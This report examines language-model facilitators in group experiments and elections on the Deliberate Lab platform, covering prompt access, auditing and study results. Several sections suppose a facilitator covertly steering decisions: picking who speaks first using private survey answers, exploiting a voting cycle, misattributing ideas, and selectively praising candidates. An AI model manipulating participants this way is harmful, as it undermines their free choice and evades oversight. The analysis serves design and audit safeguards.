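# Language-model facilitators in group experiments and elections, and their influence on participants

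## What a facilitator does in a group experiment, and what counts as influence

A facilitator guides a group's discussion without having a vote in its decision. Human facilitators keep time, ask questions, bring in people who have said little and summarize the discussion so far. Companies, public agencies and charities all hire them. Researchers have recently begun to give the job to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, partly because human facilitators are expensive. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked up the fees of professional facilitators in the United States and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day, which hardly anyone will pay for a ten-minute online chat.

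Researchers study how such a model affects a group by putting it into live experiments. Strangers talk in a text chat and then make a decision, such as how to divide a sum of money or whom to hire. The model has no vote, but its messages may affect the decision. Members can't easily notice this because they never see the conversation they would have had without the model.

### One experiment, stage by stage

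These experiments run in *stages*, which are steps such as a survey, a group chat, an election or a payout. In an invented example with three stages, Ana, Ben and Carla are strangers who each have to say how to divide $100 between a food bank and an animal shelter.

1. Each enters a division privately. Ana gives the food bank $70, Ben gives it $50 and Carla $30.
2. The three talk for five minutes in a text chat. A language model also posts there, under the name "Facilitator".
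3. Each enters a division again, privately, and is free to repeat the old one.

The researcher gets two answers from every member and a transcript of the chat that took place between the two answers. The second answer, like the first, has to be private, because someone who gives way in the chat may return to their old figure in private. The example follows the charity task in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), which was built on Deliberate Lab, a platform for live experiments with several participants. Those groups also had three members, but they divided real donations among three charities.

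The model's posts depend on its prompt, the text that the researcher's software sends it with each request for a message. The prompt contains instructions ("help the group agree on a split") and data, and *access* means the data that the software includes. Access was narrow in the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, where the facilitator received the chat so far with its timestamps, the names of those present and the time left, along with general instructions. Access is wide if the software also includes the answers from stage 1, because the model can then post about Carla's $30 before she has mentioned it to anyone.

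The researcher also decides when the facilitator posts. It can post on a fixed schedule, or a model can rate, after each new message, whether stepping in would help. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method.

Facilitators also differ in who sees their messages. A *shared facilitator* posts to the whole group, so Ana, Ben and Carla all see the same messages. A *private facilitator* writes to only one member, and each of the three may have one. Córdova and colleagues built both versions to compare them. The terms don't specify what a facilitator can read, and Ana's private facilitator may well have the entire group chat in its prompt. With private facilitators, Ana may get one argument and Ben the opposite one, and neither will find out unless they tell each other.

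### Messages about the talk and messages about the decision

Researchers studying human facilitators have long distinguished between managing a discussion and contributing to it. Miranda and Bostrom (1999) studied the two separately in *Meeting Facilitation*, and researchers working on language models have since adopted the distinction.

A *process intervention* is a message about how the group talks, such as a summary or an invitation for a quiet member to speak. In the charity example, the facilitator might write, "Carla, you haven't said how you would split the money. What did you have in mind?" A *content intervention* adds a fact, an argument or a recommendation about the decision, such as "The shelter has hardly any other donors, so I would give it at least $60."

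Many messages are harder to classify than those two. Suppose Carla has written that she leans towards the animals but has given no figure, and the facilitator posts: "So far we have two proposals, 70/30 and 50/50." The summary is accurate and recommends nothing, but it leaves out Carla's view, and the group may well spend the rest of the chat discussing only figures between Ana's and Ben's.

The devil's advocate is harder to classify. When a group seems to be agreeing too fast, Córdova and colleagues' facilitator names the current favourite, picks a rival candidate and gives strong reasons for the rival. Under the definitions above, this is a content intervention, because a reason for choosing a candidate is an argument about the decision. This holds even though the facilitator's prompt omits the ratings that show which candidate is best. Córdova and colleagues count the message as work on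 the process because of that omission.

The professional ideal is that facilitators are neutral because they manage the process and stay out of the content. In *Third Party Group Facilitation*, a study of how organisations use human facilitators, Jay doubts that staying out of the content makes them neutral. Jay quotes Schuman, another writer on facilitation, who says that whoever manages the process has an enormous influence on it and consequently on the outcome. That seems right. If the invitation to Carla brings out something that changes Ana's mind, a pure process intervention has changed the decision. For some tasks, producing such changes is the whole reason to have a facilitator.

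### The hidden-profile task

The *hidden-profile task* shows this best. A group chooses among options, and its members can identify the best one only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. The task goes back to work by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus in the 1980s.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must choose a site for a clinic, either Hill Road or River Street. Each gets a sheet of facts. Every fact is an advantage of one of the sites, all advantages count equally, and there are no other facts to consider.

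| | Advantages of River Street on the sheet | Advantages of Hill Road on the sheet | The sheet favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | bus stop, parking | low rent | River Street, 2 to 1 |
| Ben | bus stop, parking | step-free entrance | River Street, 2 to 1 |
| Carla | bus stop, parking | room to expand | River Street, 2 to 1 |
| All sheets together | bus stop, parking | low rent, step-free entrance, room to expand | Hill Road, 3 to 2 |

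All three arrive favouring the worse site. If they vote right away, River Street wins unanimously and everyone leaves pleased. If Ana and Ben mention their private facts and Carla says nothing, each site has two facts in its favour. Hill Road comes out ahead only if Carla speaks too. That is unlikely, because only one person can bring up the room to expand, while all three can bring up the bus stop.

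The tasks in real experiments are larger, and their difficulty depends partly on whether the members' sheets favour the same option. In the task of Alsobay and colleagues, every member's sheet favours the same wrong option, as it does here. Córdova and colleagues gave each member a sheet that favours a different candidate, so their groups start with a disagreement to discuss.

The task appeals to researchers because it has a right answer and a countable list of facts. It also lets them test a *blind facilitator*, one that lacks the facts that determine which option is best. Facilitators can be blind to different degrees. The prompt used by Alsobay and colleagues contains no facts about the options. The shared facilitator of Córdova and colleagues has a list of which member holds which kind of information, but not the ratings themselves. In the clinic example, such a list would show that Carla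 has information about the building, but not what that information is. A facilitator with this list can direct each question to the member who has the relevant information. Either kind of facilitator stays blind only until the members start talking, because the prompt includes the transcript of their messages.

### Four things that can change

A facilitator may change how much the members agree, which option they choose, who speaks, and how they feel about the process. These effects are easy to confuse. Greater agreement does not imply that the group had a better discussion or made a better decision.

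The table below uses invented figures for the $100 example. The first row shows one way the chat might end without a facilitator, and each later row changes one thing. The last column is the members' average rating, from 1 to 5, of the statement "I felt heard".

| | Final amounts for the food bank (Ana, Ben, Carla) | Average | Gap between highest and lowest | Messages sent (Ana, Ben, Carla) | "I felt heard" |
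|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | $60, $50, $40 | $50 | $20 | 9, 8, 3 | 3 |
| Only agreement changes | $50, $50, $50 | $50 | $0 | 9, 8, 3 | 3 |
| Only the choice changes | $70, $60, $50 | $60 | $20 | 9, 8, 3 | 3 |
| Only who speaks changes | $60, $50, $40 | $50 | $20 | 7, 7, 6 | 3 |
| Only feelings change | $60, $50, $40 | $50 | $20 | 9, 8, 3 | 4 |

*Consensus* means how closely the members' individual answers agree, whatever they agree on. In the second row, consensus becomes perfect, but the money goes where it would have gone anyway. In the third row, consensus stays exactly the same, but the shelter loses $10 if the payout follows the average. A researcher who measured only agreement would report in that case that the facilitator did nothing. Members can also reach complete consensus on the wrong answer, as they do in the clinic example with three votes for River Street.

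The last two rows separate things that people tend to call "inclusion". Carla can double her share of the messages without changing anyone's answer or feeling better about the chat. She can also feel heard without saying any more than before, perhaps because the facilitator thanked her by name.

In a real group, several of these will usually change at once. They still need to be measured separately, and Parisi and colleagues argue that anyone who evaluates a facilitator should distinguish between the four.

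### Compared with what?

*Influence*, in the broad sense, is any difference the facilitator makes to what participants say, believe or choose. *Steering* is the narrower kind of influence that moves decisions towards or away from a particular option, whether or not anyone intended it. Identifying either one requires comparing the chat with how it would have gone without the facilitator, but nobody can rerun Ana, Ben and Carla's conversation with the model switched off. Their first answers can't serve as the comparison, because talking to two other people changes answers with or without a facilitator.

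So researchers recruit many groups and let chance decide which of them get the facilitator. This is *random assignment*. The groups that do the same task without the facilitator form the *control condition*. Stubborn people, generous people and people who type fast then end up on both sides in roughly equal numbers, and a difference between the two sets of groups that is too large to put down to luck is the facilitator's doing. (How large is too large is a statistical question, and with small groups an awkward one.)

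The control group determines what an experiment can show about a facilitator. Córdova and colleagues compare their facilitators with no facilitation, reasoning that most groups work without any. This comparison can show whether the model makes a difference, but not whether a person or a single line of advice would have made the same difference. To test that, Alsobay and colleagues also included groups with a human facilitator and groups that saw only a written reminder to share what they knew.

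### When influence is objectionable

A facilitator has to influence the group to be useful. If it asks Carla a question, her answer reveals that Hill Road has room to expand, and the group switches to Hill Road, the facilitator has moved the decision towards a particular option, and the members would presumably thank it. A complaint about a facilitator therefore needs more than evidence that it moved the group, and three features would supply what is missing.

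A facilitator can also influence a group in a direction that nobody chose. Suppose a model tends to repeat the first number anyone posts, and people who favour the food bank tend to post first. The shelter then loses money, although the researcher never wrote such an instruction and the members never asked for it, so nobody can give a reason for the shift. This is harder to excuse than influence in the clinic example, where one could at least reply that the group ended up at the better site, because there is no correct way to divide the $100. The problem is worse when one model facilitates many groups. Human facilitators differ, so over many groups their leanings should partly cancel out. Parisi and colleagues count it as an advantage of their method that a fixed facilitator removes this variation, and for an experiment it is one. Outside the laboratory, though, the same model with the same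 prompt would lean the same way in a thousand meetings.

Concealment is a separate complaint, and it applies even when somebody chose the direction in which the facilitator steers the group. One public-sector manager told Jay, "We actually use facilitators to drive groups", and added that managers already know where they want to go when they sit down with a facilitator. Participants who think the facilitator is neutral can't argue against that direction or discount what the facilitator says. A language model's strategy can be concealed even when its presence is disclosed. Parisi and colleagues told participants whenever a model was in the chat, but used labels such as "Facilitator 1" and did not reveal which strategy the model was following. That is sound practice in an experiment, where a descriptive label might influence people's answers. In a workplace tool or a public consultation, it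 would be much harder to defend withholding the facilitator's strategy or what data it has.

In a group of three, leaving out a participant's name does little to protect an answer given in confidence. Carla entered her $30 privately. If the facilitator has access to stage 1, it might post, "One of you would rather give most of this to the shelter." Ana knows that she isn't the one, and if Ben has already posted his even split, she can tell that it's Carla.

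A facilitator can also use what a participant has confided without revealing it to others. The opening survey of Parisi and colleagues asks people whether they try to avoid conflict in groups, which is an ordinary question for a researcher to ask. But if a facilitator's prompt included the answers, the facilitator could use them to identify the member most likely to give way under pressure. Carla gave the researcher her answer, but not so that a facilitator could use it to get her to agree.

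If the researcher instead tells the participant in the stage 1 instructions that the facilitator will have her answer, she can decide what to write with that in mind. She may then write something more guarded than her real view, and the researcher would lose the honest first answer that the experiment needed.

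## Deliberate Lab: how a facilitator is given other participants' answers

The researcher who sets up the experiment decides whether the facilitator's prompt includes Carla's private $30. On Deliberate Lab, the platform that Parisi and colleagues used, adding it takes no programming. Google DeepMind's code for the platform is open, so other institutions can run and change their own copies. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works and how researchers used it during a year of public access. The paper covers what a researcher can let a facilitator do, but it does not test whether facilitators change decisions, which requires experiments with human groups.

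### Stages, cohorts and mediators

A researcher builds an experiment by putting ready-made stages in order. Besides surveys and chats, the platform has stages for quizzes, rankings, elections and payouts. A "reveal" stage shows participants each other's answers or the result of a vote. One type of survey asks the same question about every member of the group, such as how convincing that person was. Researchers who need something else can program it. One economics student added a bargaining game for three players, each with a private AI assistant.

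Participants go through the stages in *cohorts*, groups whose members share the same chats and elections. Ana, Ben and Carla would form one cohort. Many cohorts can run at once, and the researcher can move people between them, for instance to bring together people who disagree.

Deliberate Lab calls a facilitator a *mediator*. Qian and colleagues define it as a language model attached to a single stage, and add that the experimenter can give it data from other stages, including participants' answers. According to Deliberate Lab's *Agent design*, mediators read and write messages only in chat stages. The platform also has AI participants, which go through the whole experiment and can fill in surveys and rankings, but a mediator does neither and so has no vote.

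According to Deliberate Lab's *Add LLM agent mediators to chat*, the researcher creates one persona, with a display name and a model, and writes a separate prompt for each chat in which it will be active. The same "Facilitator" can therefore appear in two chats, but in the second it receives the first chat only if the researcher adds it to the second prompt. Participants see the same name both times and can't tell whether the first chat was included.

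A mediator in a group chat is a shared facilitator, and one in a private chat is a private facilitator. Because the two chats are separate stages, the private conversation normally comes before or after the group's. A researcher who wants a facilitator to advise Carla privately while she negotiates with the others has to program a stage for it, as the economics student did.

### From Carla's answer to the facilitator's message

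Suppose Carla enters $30 for the food bank in the first survey. Her browser holds the figure until she submits it, and the software then stores it in a database. According to Deliberate Lab's *Platform design*, each type of stage stores participants' answers separately from its public data. In an election, for example, each vote is private, and the software uses the votes to update the winner in the cohort's shared data. At this point Ben cannot see Carla's $30.

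The researcher decides in advance whether the facilitator has access to a survey. The prompt editor shows a list of items that the researcher can add, remove and reorder. Some items are text the researcher writes, such as "ensure politeness". Others are *stage context*, which Deliberate Lab defines as everything the participant sees in that stage. For a chat, this includes the messages so far and the list of people present. To give the facilitator access to the survey, the researcher adds the survey's stage context to the list.

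The software then turns each selected stage into text. Deliberate Lab's *Adding a new stage*, a guide for programmers, describes a function that can take a list of participants and write their answers into that text. The finished prompt might look like this (the wording is invented):

> You are the facilitator of a group that is dividing $100 between a food bank and an animal shelter. Help everyone take part, and stay neutral.
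>
> Survey "Your first division". Amount for the food bank: Ana $70, Ben $50, Carla $30.
>
> Group chat. Present: Ana, Ben, Carla. At 14:02:10 Ana wrote: "I'd start with 70 for the food bank."

The second paragraph gives the facilitator access to the other participants' answers. The first instructs the model to stay neutral but doesn't specify what it may do with the three figures, and a researcher could easily forget to add that instruction.

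When Ana posts her message, the software calls the model, as it does whenever someone posts in the chat. The researcher can require a minimum number of messages before the facilitator may respond, and the sample facilitator in Deliberate Lab's tutorial, *Codelab*, waits for three. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the platform's models react to people and don't start interactions themselves. A facilitator meant to draw out quiet members can therefore do so only after someone has posted. A fixed opening message partly solves this problem, and Deliberate Lab's *Changelog* lists it among the additions of October 2025.

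The model's answer has separate fields for the message, an explanation, and a yes-or-no value called *shouldRespond*. If the value is no, the group sees nothing. Qian and colleagues introduced this field because the early models replied to almost every message. Researchers can also define their own fields. A safety moderator might rate the severity of each message from 1 to 5 and post only when the rating passes a threshold.

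Finally, the platform now has a words-per-minute setting that delays a model's messages to imitate human typing, because fast models had come to dominate the conversation. At 60 words a minute, a 40-word message takes 40 seconds to appear, more than an eighth of a five-minute chat.

That delay could make a facilitator's message out of date by the time it appears. According to Deliberate Lab's documentation, the model writes an AI participant's message before the delay begins. If the same is true for facilitators, "So far we have two proposals, 70/30 and 50/50" could appear half a minute after Carla posted a third. Anyone reading the transcript later would think the facilitator had ignored her.

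### What each level of access makes possible

The researcher can give the facilitator only the current chat or also include varying amounts of what members wrote elsewhere. This choice matters most when the facilitator has information that the members lack.

| In the prompt | Who else in the group has it | What the facilitator could do that a member could not |
|---|---|---|
| Current chat | Everyone | Little, apart from checking every message and count without tiring |
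| Earlier private chats | Only the member who wrote in each | Use a reason that Carla confided to persuade Ben |
| Earlier survey answers | Only the member who gave them | Choose whom to ask, with the likely reply already in the prompt |
| Rankings and votes | Only the member who cast them, though everyone may see the result | Pick the order of discussion that favours one option |

Qian and colleagues confirm that mediators can be given chat history and participants' answers from other stages. Each type of stage has its own code for turning its contents into text, so a researcher who adds an election or private chats to the prompt should read a finished prompt to check whether it lists every vote or only the winner, and whose private chats it includes.

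A reveal stage can remove the facilitator's advantage. If everyone sees all three first answers before the chat begins, putting those answers in the prompt gives the facilitator no information that Ana lacks, though Carla may not prefer this arrangement.

Even at the lowest level, the prompt includes the members' names as well as the conversation. The platform can assign pseudonyms such as "Anonymous Bear", and Qian and colleagues found that these sometimes led models to make puns or add emojis. The default prompts now include an instruction to ignore the meaning of such names. The puns did little harm, but a survey answer in the prompt could also affect a model's messages in unplanned ways, and that effect would be much harder to spot.

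Survey answers also let a facilitator steer the group with an ordinary question. Suppose that the first figure anyone posts pulls the others towards it. A facilitator with the survey answers in its prompt can write, "Ana, would you start us off with a number?" and the discussion begins at $70, or it can ask Carla and the discussion begins at $30. Both messages are process interventions, and both look neutral in the transcript. A facilitator without the answers could ask the same question, but it would have no basis for choosing whom to ask. A facilitator could also use the survey in which members rate each other. If Ben has rated Ana as very convincing, it can invite Ana to speak just before Ben makes up his mind.

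Rankings can give it even more control. Suppose the three are again choosing a site for a clinic, this time from three sites that each of them ranked in an earlier stage.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hill Road | River Street | Station Square |
| Ben | River Street | Station Square | Hill Road |
| Carla | Station Square | Hill Road | River Street |

Two of the three prefer Hill Road to River Street, two prefer River Street to Station Square, and two prefer Station Square to Hill Road. The facilitator makes a sensible-sounding proposal to choose between two sites first and then compare the winner with the third. If the group starts with Hill Road and River Street, Hill Road wins and then loses to Station Square. Whichever site the group leaves out of the first comparison wins, as long as everyone votes according to their ranking. A facilitator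 that has the rankings can therefore choose the clinic's site by proposing which two to compare first, without commenting on any of the sites.

If all rankings are equally likely, three people ranking three options form such a circle in only 12 of 216 cases, or one in 18, so few groups are this easy to steer. In the other 204 cases, one site beats both of the others, and the order of comparison doesn't change the result if people stick to their rankings. A facilitator with everyone's rankings has enough information to tell which kind of group it is in, but Ana doesn't, because she has only her own ranking.

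### What the participants are told

Participants may be unable to tell which level of access the researcher gave the facilitator. The Deliberate Lab tutorial includes a complete sample experiment in which a group picks a restaurant. Group members first answer a survey about the food they want and their budget, then discuss restaurants in a chat with a facilitator called "Gemini".

The sample prompt leaves out the survey answers and instructs the model to ask about cuisine and budget, so participants have to repeat what they have just entered. It also instructs the model to suggest specific restaurants, so part of this facilitator's job is to contribute content. Most designers would be tempted to add the survey answers to avoid the repetition. That would not change the sample's instructions to participants, which are "Discuss and decide on a restaurant together!"

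The platform gives researchers several places to explain more to participants. An information stage can show any text, and a terms-of-service stage requires participants to acknowledge what they have read before they continue, but researchers have to write the text themselves. Qian and colleagues don't describe any notice generated automatically from the access settings, so a researcher can widen a facilitator's access without noticing that the consent text is out of date.

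### How much researchers have used it

Google DeepMind opened the public version of Deliberate Lab in October 2024. Qian and colleagues count 88 experimenters, 597 experiments and 9,195 participant entries over the next twelve months. A person who joined two studies was presumably counted twice. The figures leave out private copies of the platform, which at least two institutions run.

More detailed figures exist only for the last six months of that year, when 38 experimenters created 222 experiments. They added mediator templates to 60 of these experiments (27%) and AI participant templates to 28.

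The mediator templates show a fair amount of interest in facilitators, but not how many people talked with one. Of the 222 experiments, 165 had no participants, and most of those were probably trials. Only 57 had participants, so at least three of the 60 experiments with a mediator template had none, and the real number may be much higher. The 9,195 entries don't show how many people talked with a facilitator either, because some large studies used no model, including an experiment on leader elections with 1,000 participants.

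The usage figures also omit what data the facilitators received. This would be worth counting, partly because 160 of the 597 experiments started as copies of existing ones. If a copy includes the facilitator's prompt, as one would expect, one researcher's choice to include survey answers in it can end up in studies whose designers never thought about it.

### What an auditor could find out

Suppose an auditor later suspects that the facilitator pushed money towards the food bank. The chat transcript would include "Ana, would you start us off with a number?" but wouldn't show that the model already had her number when it wrote this. To see that, the auditor needs the log of calls to the model. The platform's debugging panel shows the time, prompt and response for each call, and the full prompts show which answers the facilitator had at that point.

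The log also shows when the facilitator stayed silent. If it stepped in whenever the group drifted towards the shelter but not when the group drifted towards the food bank, each message might still be unobjectionable. An auditor would see the pattern only by comparing the calls where *shouldRespond* was yes with those where it was no. The explanation field may help the auditor find cases worth reading, but it is weak evidence of why the model responded or stayed silent, because the model generates that text along with the rest of its output.

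Researchers can download an archive with the experiment's configuration, chat transcripts, survey answers and what Qian and colleagues call structured logs. They don't specify whether these logs include every call to the model. The sample code in the Deliberate Lab tutorial reads four parts of an export (the experiment, its stages, its cohorts and its participants), and none is an obvious place for model calls. Anyone planning an audit should check in a trial run whether the export includes every call.

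Once a participant has joined, the researcher can no longer edit the stages, but can still change a facilitator's prompt or model mid-session. This helps when a facilitator isn't working as intended, but ten groups could then talk with one facilitator and the next ten with a milder one, under the same name and in the same experimental condition. If the archive keeps only the latest prompt, the record for the first ten groups will be wrong.

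Researchers can also affect the conversation by writing to participants during a chat or by using the dashboard to submit input on a participant's behalf. Deliberate Lab's *Help/alert panel* describes a side panel where participants who are stuck can ask for help and see the researcher's reply. These features are useful when someone is confused and time is limited, but an auditor has to rule out their influence before attributing an odd result to the facilitator.

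The platform deletes data after six months to comply with European privacy law, so Qian and colleagues could count mediator templates for only half of the year. Peer review can easily take longer than that, and the platform may no longer have the prompts by the time a reviewer asks for them.

Deliberation Lab, a different platform with a similar name, handles records more strictly. According to its *Readers and Reviewers*, it typically sends exports straight to a repository that keeps every version, so an auditor can check that nobody has added or removed rows. It also records the exact version of the platform that collected the data, which is useful because updates may affect how a facilitator behaves. For example, Deliberate Lab's October 2025 update fixed problems with the triggers for chat messages and the setting for how many turns a model may take, so the same prompt may have produced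 a more talkative or a quieter facilitator before the update than after it.

### Three simple rules and what they cost

The first rule is to give the facilitator only the data its job requires. A facilitator that keeps time and invites quiet members to speak needs only the current chat. Without the survey answers, it can't reveal them or use them to decide whom to ask first. But it also can't detect that Carla holds a view she hasn't mentioned, and it uses part of a short chat to ask questions that people have already answered. Including only the group's average would be a compromise, but it does little to keep answers private in a group of three. If the facilitator posts that the average is $50, the three amounts add up to $150. Ana can subtract her own $70 and the $50 that Ben has posted to work out that Carla's answer was $30.

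Researchers can test whether a facilitator needs participants' answers by providing them in half of the cohorts and withholding them in the other half. They can do this in Deliberate Lab because mediators are added to each cohort separately, but they need two facilitator configurations. According to Deliberate Lab's *Variables*, the feature that assigns different values to different cohorts is still at an early stage and doesn't work with mediators. Recruiting enough groups to detect a difference takes more effort than setting up the second configuration.

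The second rule is to freeze the prompt and the choice of model before the first real session, so that all groups in a condition get the same instructions and the published prompt is the one participants encountered. Researchers can still edit freely in trial runs. If a frozen facilitator misbehaves in a real session, the researcher can pause it, but must then decide what to do with that group's results. Dropping them is risky, because a facilitator may well misbehave mostly in heated discussions, and the remaining groups would then be calmer than the control groups. It's safer to keep such groups in the analysis and report the pause. Even when the choice of model is frozen, the company that runs the model may change it under the same name.

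The third rule is to tell participants, before they answer, which answers the facilitator will have. A sentence like "The facilitator will see the amount you enter here, together with your name" is enough, but "An AI facilitator will join the chat" is too vague. Participants then know which answers the prompt contains. This won't help Carla notice that the facilitator keeps asking Ana first, so the other two rules are still needed.

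Participants may give guarded first answers if they are told the facilitator will see them. To avoid this, the researcher can ask twice. The first question is labeled as being for the researcher alone, and the second asks what the participant would like the facilitator to know. The researcher still gets an honest starting point, and Carla can choose not to tell the facilitator about her $30. However, the survey gets longer, and some participants will wonder why they are being asked the same question again.

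None of the three rules protects the records from deletion. To keep them, the researcher has to download them, including the model calls, soon after the last session. The researcher then holds people's private answers for longer than the platform would, and has to mention this in the consent text too.

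## A leader election in groups of four, and what a facilitator could change in it

Groups on Deliberate Lab can also elect a leader from among their members. In one large study, strangers chatted, elected a leader and earned a bonus that depended on how well the leader then did a task. No AI facilitator took part, so the study shows how such an election goes without one and how few votes decide it.

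In their paper on the platform, Qian and colleagues describe a study by psychologists on whether gender affects who becomes leader. It had 1,000 participants in 250 groups of four, each with two men and two people who did not identify as men. Members of half the groups built profiles that showed their gender, while the rest appeared under animal names. The paper gives no election results.

Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, do report results for the same task, on the same platform and with the same two kinds of profile. They enrolled 824 people and analysed the 748 who were in groups where everyone finished, 187 groups in all. They don't explain how these people relate to the 1,000, so the two samples may not come from separate studies.

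### The task and the vote

The task, "Lost at Sea", is a group exercise from a 1975 handbook for facilitators. Participants imagine they are on a raft with ten salvaged items. In the online version, they see pairs of items, such as a mirror and a floating seat cushion, and judge which item in each pair matters more for survival. An answer is correct if it matches the choice of a panel of survival experts.

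1. Each member answers five pairs alone.
2. The four discuss the pairs in a text chat.
3. Each member states, from 0 to 10, how much they would like to lead. The two with the highest ratings become the candidates.
4. Each member ranks the other three.
5. The leader answers five new pairs on behalf of the group.

All four members answer the new pairs, so the researchers can see who would have been the best leader. Participants received £9 for about 35 minutes and could earn up to £4 more, partly through their leader's score.

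According to Deliberate Lab's *Create experiment* documentation, a researcher sets up the vote by adding a "Ranking/Election" stage, in which participants rank either items or each other. If the researcher selects "Conduct an election", the software computes a winner from the rankings. Qian and colleagues report that it uses a Condorcet method, with a Borda count to break ties, though the documentation doesn't specify the counting rule.

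A Condorcet method compares the candidates two at a time and elects the one who beats each of the others. Sometimes nobody does, as with the three clinic sites that beat each other in a circle, and the method needs an extra rule. CIVS's *The Marquis de Condorcet*, a help page of an online voting service, lists five such rules and notes that they usually give the same result. A Borda count awards points for each place on a ballot. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

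### Who won

| | Gender visible (88 groups) | Animal names (99 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that elected a man | 57 (65%) | 54 (55%) |
| Men's average willingness to lead | 6.67 | 6.44 |
| Other members' average willingness to lead | 5.47 | 5.62 |
| How far the leader scored below the best member | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| Part of this gap from groups where the best member was not a candidate | 5.0 points | 6.5 points |
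| Part from groups where the best member stood and lost | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |

Men did not do significantly better at the leader's task. Where gender was visible, they averaged 3.21 correct answers out of five, and the other members averaged 3.14. Men were more eager to lead, though, even when animal names hid gender.

Qian and colleagues call the shortfall in the fourth row the optimal leader gap, which is the best member's score minus the elected leader's. They split it by whether the best member was a candidate, because the two cases need different remedies. A capable person who gives a low willingness rating needs encouragement before the vote. If that person runs and loses, the voters have misjudged the candidates.

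They conclude that hiding gender reduced the bias towards men, because the share of male leaders was significantly above half only where gender was visible. That doesn't establish a difference between the two conditions. Men won 57 of 88 elections where gender was visible and 54 of 99 where it was hidden, a gap of 10 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 24 (calculated for this report). Hiding gender may well help, but there were too few elections to tell.

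### Models that judged the same chats

*To Mask or to Mirror* mainly studies whether language models can stand in for the people in such an experiment. For every participant, Qian and colleagues had a model play a person with the same age, sex, background and survey answers. These simulated members read the real group's chat and then rated their willingness to lead, ranked the others and did the leader's task. They never wrote in a chat themselves, because in trial runs conversations between models had gone in directions that the human conversations never did.

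When gender was visible, Gemini's simulated groups elected the same person as the human group 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. When gender was hidden, Gemini and GPT matched the human choice more often than chance only if the group had elected a man. Qian and colleagues suspect that the models associate leadership with confident language, which men may use more often, but they have not yet tested this on the transcripts.

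Claude's groups agreed less with the human ones but seemed to elect better leaders, with a gap of only 2% where gender was visible. Qian and colleagues infer that Claude was correcting for human bias, and suggest that this could be useful in mediation. But much of the result can be explained by ties, since it's easy to elect one of the best members when several share the top score. Claude's simulated members had very similar scores, with less than half the spread of the human ones, and in 82 of the 88 groups a man and a non-man tied for the top score.

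The models were also small and from spring 2025, so the differences between companies may not apply to their current models. Qian and colleagues point out that the design can show how human conversation influences a model, but not how the model would influence people.

### Where a facilitator could affect the election

Suppose a researcher added a facilitator to the chat. Everything in this part is a possibility, not a finding from an experiment.

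Process and content interventions are hard to separate here, because the group is choosing a leader from among its own members. "Rose, why did you pick the rope?" is an ordinary invitation to speak, but it also gives one possible leader a chance to impress the voters.

Qian and colleagues print the chat of a real group in which one member, Rose, mostly types the names of items without giving reasons. If a facilitator asked her to explain, she might reveal that she knows a lot about ropes, or that she guessed. Either way, the others would learn something about her that they would not learn about a member the facilitator left alone.

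A facilitator could also influence the election by crediting an idea to the wrong person. In the same chat, Jon argues for mosquito netting because it could catch fish. Serena, who had preferred the rope, changes her mind in favor of the netting, and Steve then repeats the point about fish. A facilitator that posted "Serena thinks the netting could catch fish" would report her view accurately but give her credit for Jon's idea. Anyone who skimmed the chat would then have a reason to rank Serena above Jon.

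Summaries create a similar problem even if the researcher asks for neutrality. Under another sample prompt in Deliberate Lab's *Create a Demo Experiment via API*, the tutorial with the restaurant example, the facilitator has to summarise key points, stay neutral and encourage everyone, in one or two sentences. Two sentences can't cover everything four people said about five pairs of items. If the model keeps the points that came with a reason, Jon will appear in most of the summaries and Rose in hardly any.

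The facilitator could also affect when the discussion ends. Members of Jon's group agreed among themselves when to finish with a pair. If a facilitator wrote "Shall we move on?" right after Jon's argument, he would have the last word, but waiting a minute might let Steve make a better case for the rope. Besides *shouldRespond*, Qian and colleagues describe a Deliberate Lab field called *readyToEndChat*, which lets a researcher have the model assess during the chat whether it is time to stop.

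Finally, a facilitator could influence who becomes a candidate. The willingness rating after the chat is titled "Willingness to lead update", so members had apparently given an earlier one. If the facilitator's prompt included those earlier ratings, the model could identify someone just below the top two, and complimenting that person's reasoning might be enough to make them a candidate. Praising a rival could have the opposite effect, since the instructions for the simulated members, which followed the human ones where possible, suggest a lower rating to anyone who finds another member more capable.

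A facilitator could use the same access to improve the election. In some groups the best performer never became a candidate, and encouraging hesitant members might lead more of the best performers to run. But the facilitator would have to choose whom to encourage before anyone knew who was best at the task.

### How one vote changes the leader

A facilitator that changed one voter's mind would often change the winner in a group of four, but almost never in a national election. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan are electing a leader. All four can stand, nobody can vote for themselves, and whoever gets the most first choices wins. This is simple plurality, which is not the rule the study used.

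| Voter | First choice | First choice after Dan switches |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Ben |
| Ben | Carla | Carla |
| Carla | Ana | Ana |
| Dan | Ana | Ben |
| Result | Ana 2, Ben 1, Carla 1 | Ben 2, Ana 1, Carla 1 |

Dan's switch takes a vote from Ana and gives it to Ben, which reverses the result even though the other three members vote as before. A 2-1-1 split is common. If four people can each vote for any of the other three, there are 81 possible combinations of votes, and 48 of them (59%) produce this split.

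The study's own rule leaves the decision to even fewer people. Suppose that Ana and Ben gave the highest willingness ratings and are the only candidates. Neither can rank themselves, so their two ballots have no net effect on the comparison between them, whether the software ignores the missing name or treats it as last. The result then depends on Carla and Dan. If they agree, their choice wins, and if they disagree, the comparison is a tie.

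The Borda count then has to break the tie, and here the candidates' own ballots can matter. Suppose the four rank each other like this, and the count uses the whole rankings:

| Voter | Ranking | Points for Ana | Points for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Ana, Ben, Dan | 2 | 1 |
| Dan | Ben, Ana, Carla | 1 | 2 |
| Ana | Ben, Carla, Dan | – | 2 |
| Ben | Carla, Dan, Ana | 0 | – |
| Total | | 3 | 5 |

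Ben wins because Ana ranked him first and he ranked her last. A facilitator that praised Ben's reasoning in the chat could have made him the leader by raising only Ana's opinion of him.

### How large an effect a study could miss

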